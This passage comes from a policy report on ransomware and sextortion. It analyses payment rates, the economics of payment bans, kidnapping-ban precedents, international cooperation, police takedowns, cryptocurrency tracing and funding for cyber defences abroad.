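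Other evidence suggests that attacks did rise, though by less than 50%. Ransomware complaints to the FBI, which don't depend on leak sites, grew by 14% in 2025. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 victims on leak sites in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. Coveware's payment rate fell by only about five percentage points over that period, which would increase posts by about 7%, so refusals explain little of the 45% rise. The Flashpoint report also gives a payment rate of 28% and an 8% fall in payments beside its 2026 count, but these match Chainalysis's figures for 2025 and aren't new evidence.

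Cheaper attacks are a better explanation. Revenue was flat in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by half, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. But the average price of access to a hacked organisation fell by 69%, from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Access is only one of an attacker's costs, and the dates don't match exactly, but profit per attack may not have fallen. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes this pattern in Akira, a ransomware group that exploited one software flaw to attack many mid-sized firms. The attacks cost little and the demands were fairly low, but an unusually high share of victims paid.

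Larger payments from some victims also make up for refusals by others. The median ransom in Chainalysis's data rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's cases nearly tripled to $1.9 million while the median halved, because a few victims paid very large sums. Many of the largest payments came from law firms that feared exposure of their clients' records. A ban limited to public bodies and critical infrastructure would not cover those payments.

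Supporters of bans can reply that payment rates haven't yet fallen far enough. In the earlier example, with attempts costing $50, a 2% success rate and $60,000 ransoms, attackers break even when about 4% of victims pay. The payment rate has fallen from 77% to 19%, which is still well above that point. A ban that stopped nine in ten of the remaining payments would bring the rate to 1.9%, below break-even, and attacks might then drop suddenly. This is a strong argument against reading the recent trend as proof that bans fail, but it depends on the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs 70 cents, attackers break even when only about one victim in 1,700 pays, and no realistic ban could push the rate that low.

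These payment figures all end by June 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported that autumn. If AI has lowered attackers' costs further since then, they can still profit at even lower payment rates.

### What attackers do after victims refuse

The CL0P group's campaigns are close to a natural experiment. The group exploits one flaw in widely used file-transfer software to steal data from many organisations at once, then demands money to keep the data private. Veeam gives approximate results for three of these campaigns.

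| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | More than 100 | Nearly 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | More than 2,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None |

The payment rate fell by a factor of eight between the first two campaigns, but the number of payers probably rose, from about 20 to about 50. The lower rate therefore didn't necessarily leave CL0P worse off. Apparently nobody paid in the Cleo campaign, but the group went on to exploit Oracle's business software.

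One complete failure evidently didn't persuade CL0P to stop. It may have expected the Oracle data to be more valuable, or earned enough from earlier campaigns to afford a loss. Criminals facing a ban might similarly take several unprofitable years to give up, and some would change methods first. Veeam noted that Akira and Qilin, the groups gaining ground in late 2025, still encrypted files, and predicted that others would return to encryption. That hadn't happened by the second quarter of 2026, when fewer of Coveware's cases reached encryption and 76% of its cases involved theft.

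A larger dataset could show whether other groups behave the same way. In *The Ransomware Decade*, Sarabi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compiled a record of ransomware incidents from public reports and studied what followed large payments and high-profile refusals. Their dataset, *Artifacts for "The Ransomware Decade"* (2025), covers incidents reported before December 2024 and lists the victim, the attacker, the date and what each side did, with supporting news passages for each entry.

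This approach can suggest whether criminals respond to news of a payment, but it is biased because victims publicise refusals and conceal payments. Some apparent refusals may therefore be secret payments. A refusal also differs from a ban because an attacker who hears that one hospital refused may still hope the next will pay, while a credible ban makes payment by any hospital seem less likely. Researchers could use the same records to compare states with and without bans, but each state would still have too few attacks for them to detect a modest effect.

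### What kidnapping bans achieved

Governments have tried to stop ransom payments to kidnappers for much longer. The best-known example is Italy's 1991 law, which required judges to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and close relatives so that the family couldn't raise the money. Kidnappings became rare over the following decade, and supporters of ransomware bans often credit the law.

The timing makes this doubtful. Italian kidnappings had already fallen from a peak of about 75 in 1977 to roughly ten to twenty a year in the late 1980s. Police had become better at finding the gangs, and organised criminals were making more money from drugs. Some families also got round the freeze by borrowing from friends. The law may have helped to end the kidnappings, but a simple comparison of the years before and after 1991 overstates its effect because the number was already falling.

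Colombia's kidnapping numbers are weak evidence for or against payment bans, because its ban lasted only a few months. A 1993 law punished people who paid ransoms, but the Constitutional Court struck down that part within the year, largely because a person may have to pay to save a life. Kidnappings rose to more than 3,000 a year around 2000, then fell sharply during a long military and police campaign.

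In Nigeria, the obstacle has been enforcement. The Senate voted in April 2022 to punish paying a ransom with at least 15 years in prison. But about 65% of households affected by kidnapping had paid a ransom, according to a survey the National Bureau of Statistics published in 2024. Kidnappers know that the threat of prison does little to deter a parent who expects their child to be killed.

Studies of terrorist kidnappings have larger samples. *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) divides countries into three groups by how often they gave in to kidnappers, and uses a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to change at unknown dates. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' negotiating successes were followed by 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the longer period from 1978, the increase was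 26% to 57%.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017), a study for the American think tank New America, reached a seemingly contrary conclusion. It examined the cases of 1,185 Westerners kidnapped by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, and found no clear evidence that the American and British refusal to make concessions protected those countries' citizens from capture. But hostages from countries that refused concessions fared worse. Jihadist groups freed about 81% of their hostages from European Union countries, excluding Britain, but only 25% of their American hostages.

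The first study's result may be exaggerated, because concessions and kidnappings can both rise when a conflict worsens. Mellon and colleagues didn't know how many citizens of each country were working in dangerous places, so they couldn't calculate the risk to each person.

The two findings can also both be true. If kidnappers seize any foreigner they can find and learn the person's nationality later, a country that refuses to pay gives its own citizens no special protection. But each ransom that any country pays still encourages more kidnapping of foreigners by making it more profitable. Ransomware attackers who break in wherever they find a weakness would similarly respond to the average payment rate rather than the rule that applies to a particular victim.

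Kidnapping is an imperfect comparison for ransomware. A kidnapper has to guard and feed a hostage for weeks and risks a police raid, so a modest fall in ransoms can make the crime unprofitable. An automated attack costs little and carries almost no risk of arrest, and the attacker can sell stolen data to buyers other than the victim. However, refusing to pay for data seldom puts a life at immediate risk, so a ransomware ban should be easier to enforce than Nigeria's. It would be hardest to enforce for victims such as hospitals, where refusing to pay can endanger lives, as it can in a kidnapping.

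### The British prediction

In January 2025 the Home Office assessed the British proposals and estimated that a targeted ban would cost about £2.1 million over ten years, nearly all of it for monitoring and advice. It expected far fewer payments and, once criminals learned of the drop, fewer attacks, but it put no monetary value on any benefit because criminals' behaviour was too uncertain.

The £2.1 million excludes the extra recovery costs of victims the ban stops from paying, and those costs could easily be higher. In the earlier hospital example, the ban added £2 million to the cost of a single attack.

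The Home Office calculated how much the proposals would have to reduce the chance of a disaster to cover their cost, rather than forecasting their effect. Its main example was an attack on the electricity grid in southern and eastern England, with a 1% chance of happening each year. Reducing that chance by a hundredth, to 0.99%, would save £9.6 million over ten years, and reducing it by a twentieth, to 0.95%, would save £48 million. The larger saving would cover the highest estimated cost, £29.3 million, of a package that combined a complete ban, a review of payments and compulsory reporting.

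The government has since chosen a cheaper package. A targeted ban costing £2.1 million would need to lower the chance of the grid attack by only about 0.2%. But the Home Office acknowledged that the scenario isn't specific to ransomware, and a well-resourced attacker who wants to cut off power may not care about a ransom. Its other example was WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted the NHS in 2017. A targeted ban would need to lower the chance of a repeat by about 23%. But a payment ban might not have prevented WannaCry either, because it spread automatically and the British and American governments blamed it on North Korea.

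The Home Office was less consistent about displacement. It called the risk to the wider economy low because ransomware attacks are opportunistic, but elsewhere in the assessment it accepted that criminals deterred from attacking infrastructure might attack other sectors more.

These statements assume different kinds of attacker. Attackers who don't choose their victims won't move to organisations outside a targeted ban, but they won't avoid the ones it covers either, so the ban doesn't give those organisations the direct protection it is supposed to. Attackers who do choose might leave hospitals alone and attack private companies instead.

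The best reply is that opportunistic attackers still care about average returns. As with LoJack, an attacker who can't tell which infrastructure operators are on the unpublished list has to expect less from every British victim. If *w* is the covered organisations' share of British ransom income and *k* is the share of their payments that the ban stops, expected ransom income per attack falls by

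*w* × *k*

The Home Office counted 12,485 public bodies and assumed that 1% of private organisations, or 26,668, are critical infrastructure operators. Together, the two groups make up about 1.5% of all organisations. In the table, the ban is assumed to stop 90% of their payments.

| Assumption about ransom income | Covered share | Fall in expected income |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations yield the same on average | 1.5% | 1.3% |
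| Share equals that of government, health and justice bodies in reported attacks | 13% | 12% |
| Covered organisations are especially lucrative | 30% | 27% |

The 13% comes from dividing the 86 reports a year by the average of 664 from all organisations between 2019 and 2023. The 30% is illustrative. Even the middle estimate may be too high for Britain, because public bodies already can't use central government money to pay ransoms, and the ban can't remove payments that have already stopped.

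At the Home Office's central payment rate of 22%, with the same $60,000 ransom and 2% success rate as before, an attempt brings in $264 on average. The three assumptions in the table reduce that to about $260, $233 and $193. An attacker who spends $200 on each attempt would give up only in the third case, and one who spends $50 would continue in all three. Average revenue would have to fall by 81% to remove the second attacker's profit. A secret list can spread the effect of a ban across the country, but it can't greatly increase that effect.

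A gang choosing between countries might still respond to a difference of 12% or 27%. The Home Office suggests that attacks could move abroad, which would reduce harm to Britain. British figures would then improve, but only because the attacks had moved to other countries.

Secrecy also has limits, because about a third of the covered organisations are recognisable public bodies, and buyers of access to hacked networks can use the advertised country and industry to avoid, for example, a British water company. AI makes this sorting easier, because a system that can estimate from stolen records how much a victim could pay could also look for evidence that the victim is banned from paying. But when another attempt takes almost no effort, an attacker may not bother to check.

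Britain could learn which of these effects is strongest if it started collecting the right figures before the ban. The Home Office plans to monitor displacement, but it proposed using the first year of compulsory reporting as the baseline for measuring the fall in payments. If reporting and the ban start together, that year will already include the ban's first effects, and there will be no reliable earlier figure. Starting compulsory reporting at least a year before the ban, for both covered and uncovered organisations, would provide a baseline. Even then, with about 86 public-sector reports a year, only a large change would be detectable.

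## Cooperation between countries

Britain can ban its hospitals from paying ransoms, but it can't arrest a gang in Russia or close a careless cryptocurrency exchange abroad. Each country's defence depends partly on how other countries treat the attackers and exchanges on their territory.

Some governments cooperate. Nigeria extradited the two brothers who blackmailed Jordan DeMay, so an American court could try them. Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens, so the American charges against LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, can't bring him to court while he stays there. Russia did arrest suspected members of the REvil ransomware group in January 2022, but that cooperation largely ended after it invaded Ukraine the next month. Many police forces also lack the staff and equipment to pursue attackers even where the law allows it, according to *What To Do Against Ransomware?*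 (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024).

### Whether to ban ransom payments first

Suppose two similar countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to ban ransom payments. A ban costs the country that passes it £30 million a year in slower recoveries. It also reduces gangs' income, and the resulting fall in attacks is worth £20 million a year to each country. If only one country has a ban, gangs move attacks that do £5 million of damage a year from that country to the other. The table shows each country's yearly gain or loss compared with no ban anywhere.

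| | B bans payments | B allows payments |
|---|---|---|
| A bans payments | A gains £10m, B gains £10m | A loses £5m, B gains £15m |
| A allows payments | A gains £15m, B loses £5m | No change for either |

Countries A and B are each £5 million better off without a ban, whatever the other does. So neither imposes one, although both would gain £10 million if they acted together.

The result depends on three quantities: the cost of a ban to the country that passes it (*c*), the benefit of each ban to each country (*b*), and the value of the attacks that move abroad when only one country passes a ban (*d*).

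- A country gains by passing a ban if *b* + *d* > *c*.
- Both countries gain from a joint ban if 2*b* > *c*.
- Each would rather the other went first if *c* > 2*d*.

Displacement makes a ban more attractive to the country that passes it, because some of the attacks it would have suffered move to its neighbour. If displacement is large enough, both countries may pass bans that leave them worse off. With *b* at £10 million, *d* at £25 million and *c* still at £30 million, each country gains by passing a ban, but if both do, each ends up £10 million worse off than if neither had.

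Countries also differ in their share of victims. In the data that Meurs and colleagues collected from leak sites, about 48% of victims were American and 6% were British. If ransom income followed the same pattern, a ban that removed 12% of Britain's share, the middle estimate in the previous section, would cost gangs about 0.7% of their worldwide income. The same ban in the United States would cost them almost 6%. Britain therefore has more to gain from an American ban than America has from a British one, although these shares are rough because leak sites mostly omit victims who paid.

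The choice changes if gangs give up only when their income falls below their costs. Suppose one ban has no effect on the number of attacks, but two bans together are worth £40 million to each country.

| | B bans payments | B allows payments |
|---|---|---|
| A bans payments | A gains £10m, B gains £10m | A loses £25m, B loses £5m |
| A allows payments | A loses £5m, B loses £25m | No change for either |

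Now each country wants a ban if the other has one, but neither wants to be the only one with a ban. They could solve this by passing laws that take effect only when enough other countries have passed theirs. A conditional law wouldn't help as much in the first case, since each country would still gain by dropping out later.

In both cases, the second country can also benefit from waiting, because it can learn from the first country's results. If Britain's ban becomes law, Britain will provide that evidence at its own expense.

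### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

The main forum for agreeing on such laws is the Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI), which the United States founded in 2021. It has 76 member countries and organisations, including Interpol and the World Bank. Russia and China are not members.

The *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023) is the closest that members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI) have come to a common payment rule. In it, 46 countries and Interpol agreed that "relevant institutions" under their national governments should not pay ransoms. The pledge is subject to each country's own laws and carries no penalty. The other 29 current members are not on the published list, mostly because they joined later, but they may have accepted the pledge since.

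The pledge leaves out most victims. According to the law firm Pillsbury, in the United States it covers only the federal government, so states, cities and private companies can still pay. Pillsbury also says that governments can make exceptions in an emergency. The UK government's *UK and Singapore lead international action to support ransomware victims* (2024) interprets the pledge as a promise not to use central government funds. Central governments probably paid few ransoms before it, so the pledge removes little of the gangs' income. It may be most useful as a starting point for national laws like the British one.

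The Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023) also announced two platforms for exchanging technical signs of an attack, one from Lithuania and one from Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The US Treasury promised to share a blacklist of the cryptocurrency wallets that ransomware groups use. Members promised to help one another if attackers hit a government or an essential service.

Australia runs a website where members can ask for that help. Five countries used it in the year before the October 2025 summit, according to the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025). Close allies can call each other directly, so the low number doesn't prove that members rarely help one another. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise* reports that governments and companies both see serious gaps between the cooperation they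 want and what they have. Those gaps were the starting point for an exercise at the same summit.

Funding has been harder to sustain. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Convenes Fourth Global Gathering to Counter Ransomware* (2024) announced a CRI Fund for emergency help and training, to which members and private companies would contribute. *The International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2024), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) would administer the fund. The Trump administration closed USAID the following year, and it is unclear who, if anyone, took over the fund.

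American involvement also shrank. In 2025 the CRI held its summit outside the United States for the first time, in Singapore. *The Cyber Conundrum* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency later said almost nobody from the US administration had come. Most of the officials Iyengar interviewed cautioned against alarm, because agencies were still coordinating day to day. But in their statement that year, the members conceded that "we are failing to deter or degrade ransomware actors".

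The latest summit took place behind closed doors in Singapore on 16 October 2026. *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, 2026) reports that it ended without a joint statement or a summary from the steering committee. Members may have agreed on work they prefer to keep private, but victims and voters can't hold them to unpublished commitments.

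### The cybercrime treaties

The CRI's promises are voluntary, but two treaties create legal duties. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires members to criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud. Members must also be able to preserve electronic evidence quickly for one another and keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Britain, Nigeria, Ghana and the Philippines, but Russia, China and India have not.

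In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, which grew out of a Russian proposal. More than 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Britain, China and Russia, but not the United States. Signing alone doesn't bind a country to the treaty, which takes effect 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it. Fewer than 40 appear to have done so by early December 2026.

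The UN convention could help sextortion victims more directly than the older Budapest Convention, because members must make it a crime to share intimate images without consent. It would also let police in countries outside the Budapest Convention request evidence through a common procedure. A member that refuses to extradite someone only because he is a citizen must, if asked, pass the case to its own prosecutors. This could apply to a Russian ransomware suspect if Russia ratified the treaty, but Russian prosecutors would still decide whether the evidence justified a trial.

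Human rights groups object mainly to the range of crimes for which countries can request electronic evidence. The treaty allows requests for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so a government that imposes long sentences for criticism or for same-sex relationships could ask other countries for a critic's or a gay man's messages. Security researchers also fear prosecution, because the treaty has no firm exemption for people who break into systems to report flaws. Ordinary cybercrime laws can be misused too. Nigerian police, whose help is essential against sextortion, have arrested journalists under the country's Cybercrimes Act.

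Supporters reply that members may not interpret the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights. A country can also refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. These safeguards help much less when both governments want to silence the same critic than when the one receiving the request wants to protect the person. Democracies that ratify the treaty could reduce the risk by publishing how many requests they receive and refuse, though they can't make other members do the same.

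### Agreements on AI incidents

Two agreements from autumn 2026 deal with AI rather than crime. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, and that neither the United States nor China had signed.

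These public accounts describe no commitment to investigate extortionists, freeze ransoms or help victims. The Paris Call's signatories could choose to treat an AI-run extortion campaign as a serious incident, and other countries might then receive an early warning.

At a closed meeting in Singapore in October, several countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report more quickly when someone uses their systems for an attack, according to *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026). Such reports would have been particularly useful during the 2025 extortion campaign that relied on Claude Code.

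### What happens after police intervene

International police operations can seize a gang's servers even when its members are out of reach. Meurs and colleagues tried to measure the effects of interventions against ransomware groups. They used data on 12,250 victims that 134 groups had named on leak sites between December 2019 and early March 2024, and searched news reports and company blogs for actions against those groups. They found 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, free decryption tools and seizures of leak sites. A few came from security companies or activists rather than the police.

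In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had already stopped or changed its name before anyone intervened. In the other 17 cases, the group stopped publishing victims seven times, continued eight times and took a new name twice. (CL0P and LockBit each count twice, so these are 17 interventions rather than 17 separate groups.)

Seizing a group's leak site looks like the most effective method. Groups stopped after five of the eight interventions that included a seizure, compared with two of the nine that didn't. However, if seizures made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

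The sample is too small to give a reliable success rate. Seven out of 17 is 41%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 67%. Meurs and colleagues report that a statistically significant number of groups stopped, but they compared that number with zero, which shows only that some groups stop after an intervention. Many would have stopped anyway, since the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted 70 days, according to one estimate they cite.

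A better test would compare these groups with similar ones that nobody had disrupted. If 25% of the undisrupted groups stopped over the same period, researchers would need about 130 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 41%.

The study also did not find a reliable fall in victims among the groups that continued. CL0P named 66 victims before a set of arrests in 2021 and 464 afterwards. LockBit named 1,574 victims before police seized its servers in February 2024 and 19 afterwards, but the data end about two weeks after the seizure.

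Later evidence on LockBit is more informative. The group named 154 victims between its return in late February and mid-May 2024, compared with 268 in the same period of 2023, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*. At least 48 of the 154 were old victims that LockBit had listed again, so the number of new victims fell by at least 60%. Castaño and colleagues cite an estimate that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%. They also found that at least seven people on LockBit's new platform appeared to have been members before the operation.

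Damaging one ransomware group doesn't necessarily reduce attacks overall. Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds* (2026) reports more than 8,000 victims named on leak sites in 2025, over 50% more than in 2023. Some of the rise may come from more victims refusing to pay, and attacks might have risen faster without the police operations. But Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes affiliates repeatedly scattering after police operations and joining the surviving groups. The number of active groups fell from 85 in the third quarter of 2025 to 71 in early 2026, while the ten largest groups' share of named victims rose from 57% to 71%.

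Meurs and colleagues conclude that police should intervene often and unpredictably, instead of saving their effort for a few large operations. Paul Foster of Britain's National Crime Agency made a similar point a year after the LockBit operation, telling Computer Weekly that attacks had levelled off but would probably rise again without more operations. Governments have continued to act since then. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 developments from July to September 2026 to its list of countermeasures, including an operation against the KillSec group.

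More operations will provide larger samples, but researchers also need to measure more than whether a group's name survives. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, a study by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues paid for by the German foreign ministry, proposes judging an operation by how severely it disrupts a group, how widely the effects spread, how long they last and what signal they send to other criminals. By those measures, the LockBit operation badly damaged one group for at least several months but did not visibly shrink the wider ransomware business.

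Countries share the cost of this work unevenly. The United States took part in 20 of the 29 interventions, which is consistent with Varian's model of shared defences. Cuts to American agencies could therefore leave work undone that no other country has enough reason to take on alone.

### Tracing and freezing ransoms

Bitcoin transactions are public but don't name the wallets' owners, so investigators have to work out which payments are ransoms and who controls the wallets. In *Showing the Receipts* (2024), Cable, Gray and McCoy found a way to identify ransom payments by following the negotiators whom victims hire. Negotiators have little reason to hide where the money came from, while criminals try to hide what happens after a payment.

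The researchers identified a cluster of addresses that probably belonged to one negotiator, traced its payments, and looked for other typical signs of a ransom, such as an exact percentage split between an affiliate and the ransomware's developers. They found nearly $700 million in unreported payments. Together with known cases, their public dataset covers about $917 million, roughly a quarter of the total that Chainalysis estimated for 2019 to 2023. The same method could help a government detect a company that broke a payment ban, provided the company used a known negotiator.

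Freezing the money is harder than tracing it. No company controls bitcoin, so police have to obtain the secret key to a wallet or wait until the criminal sends the money to an exchange that will cooperate. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the FBI obtained a key and recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin the company had paid. Dutch police recovered the ransom that Maastricht University had paid to CL0P, but the loss did not stop the group. The university made a profit because bitcoin had risen in value.

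This is another weakest-link problem, because one exchange with poor checks can undo the work of all the others. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to make exchanges identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In 2025, it rated only about three in ten of the 138 jurisdictions it had reviewed as largely or fully compliant with its rules on cryptocurrency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* includes the complaint that failure to apply such rules has kept ransomware profitable.

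Closing a cryptocurrency exchange that serves criminals may only move its customers to another one. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the servers of Garantex, an exchange popular with Russian criminals, and froze more than $26 million. According to the US Treasury, Garantex's operators had already prepared a successor, Grinex, and moved customers' money there.

Even willing authorities struggle to combine what they know. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) found that national agencies can't match reports of suspicious transactions across borders, and that no institution is responsible for identifying who controls a wallet. It praises centres in Hong Kong and Singapore where bank staff and police work side by side and stop stolen money before it leaves. This approach works best for bank transfers,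 but a similar centre with staff from the largest exchanges, which a levy on exchanges could pay for, could act on ransoms within hours.

### Who pays for defences in poorer countries

A gang can practise on a poorly defended country, hide its servers there or use it to reach victims elsewhere. Richer countries therefore have both a selfish and a humanitarian reason to pay for defences abroad.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
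|---|---|---|
| US State Department | $25 million | Help for Costa Rica after a ransomware attack in 2022 |
| United States | $50 million | Recovery and defences in Albania after attacks linked to Iran |
| USAID | $95 million | An IBM contract to train staff and protect infrastructure in Albania, Moldova, Kosovo and other countries |
| European Union and Council of Europe | About €19 million from 2016 to 2024 | Training for police, prosecutors and judges |
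| Inter-American Development Bank | $8 million loan | Uruguay's national cyber defences |

The American sums come from The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* (2025). Costa Rica's $25 million was about $5 per person. With American help, one of the country's oil refineries repelled another ransomware attack at the end of 2024. The European programme reached more than a dozen countries, including Ghana and the Philippines, so it averaged less than €200,000 a year for each, which is enough to train investigators but not to pay for a response team.

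The World Bank set up a cybersecurity trust fund in 2021 with money from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The fund pays mainly for assessments and advice. Equipment and staff are more often funded through larger World Bank loans for digital government, which the borrowing country must repay. The total spent on cybersecurity is hard to state because some of it is included in these loans.

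The United States has since withdrawn much of its help. In early 2025 it cancelled more than $175 million of USAID cybersecurity programmes, and the IBM contract made up over half of that. The contract had allowed USAID to send a response team abroad within 72 hours of an attack, according to Washington Technology's *IBM contract for overseas cyber assistance canned amid USAID shutdown* (2025). The Cipher Brief's *How Trump's Foreign Aid Freeze Could Set Back U.S. Cybersecurity* reported that a freeze on foreign aid also shut down much of a separate $50 million State Department fund. Costa Rica kept its money because the Secretary of State granted an exemption.

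Countries can do some of the work themselves. *Beyond the Attack* (Flores Bustamante, 2026) reports that Brazil spent two years developing recommendations against ransomware with the Organization of American States and the Institute for Security and Technology, and published them in November 2026. Such planning costs little compared with the staff and equipment needed to carry out the plans. A donor that wants a response team to survive should promise several years of salaries.

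### Policing sextortion across borders

Sextortion creates a mismatch between who pays for policing and who benefits from it. When police in Lagos or Abidjan arrest a sextortionist, many of the people they protect live in America or Europe, while local taxpayers, who fund the police, may face more urgent crimes.

Victims' countries pay for part of the police work against offenders abroad. In 2025, the FBI announced 22 arrests in Nigeria from an operation with Nigerian, Canadian and Australian police. Each force mostly covered its own costs. Britain's Foreign Office funds an Interpol programme that supports cybercrime police across Africa. In the summer of 2025, officers in 14 African countries used that support to arrest 260 people suspected of romance scams and sextortion. Interpol linked them to 1,463 victims who had lost about $2.8 million, or about $1,900 each. In Ivory Coast alone, police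 identified 809 victims of a group that tricked people into sharing intimate images and then blackmailed them.

In South-East Asia, Australian and British police support a centre in the Philippines that investigates online child abuse. It concentrates on people who sell or livestream abuse rather than on financial sextortion. Elsewhere in the region, some sextortion comes from compounds where criminals force trafficked workers to defraud strangers online. International Justice Mission, a charity that also supports the Philippine centre, has linked hundreds of reports of child sextortion to such compounds. Arresting the workers would punish victims and leave the owners free to replace them, possibly with AI systems that can hold the same conversations.

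Foreign support for these police forces could save more than it costs. A specialist unit in West Africa that cost $1 million a year would cover its cost by preventing about 2.3% of the $44 million in sextortion losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, even without counting the suicides it might prevent. The donor would need to attach conditions on how the unit used its powers, since it could also use its tracing equipment against journalists.
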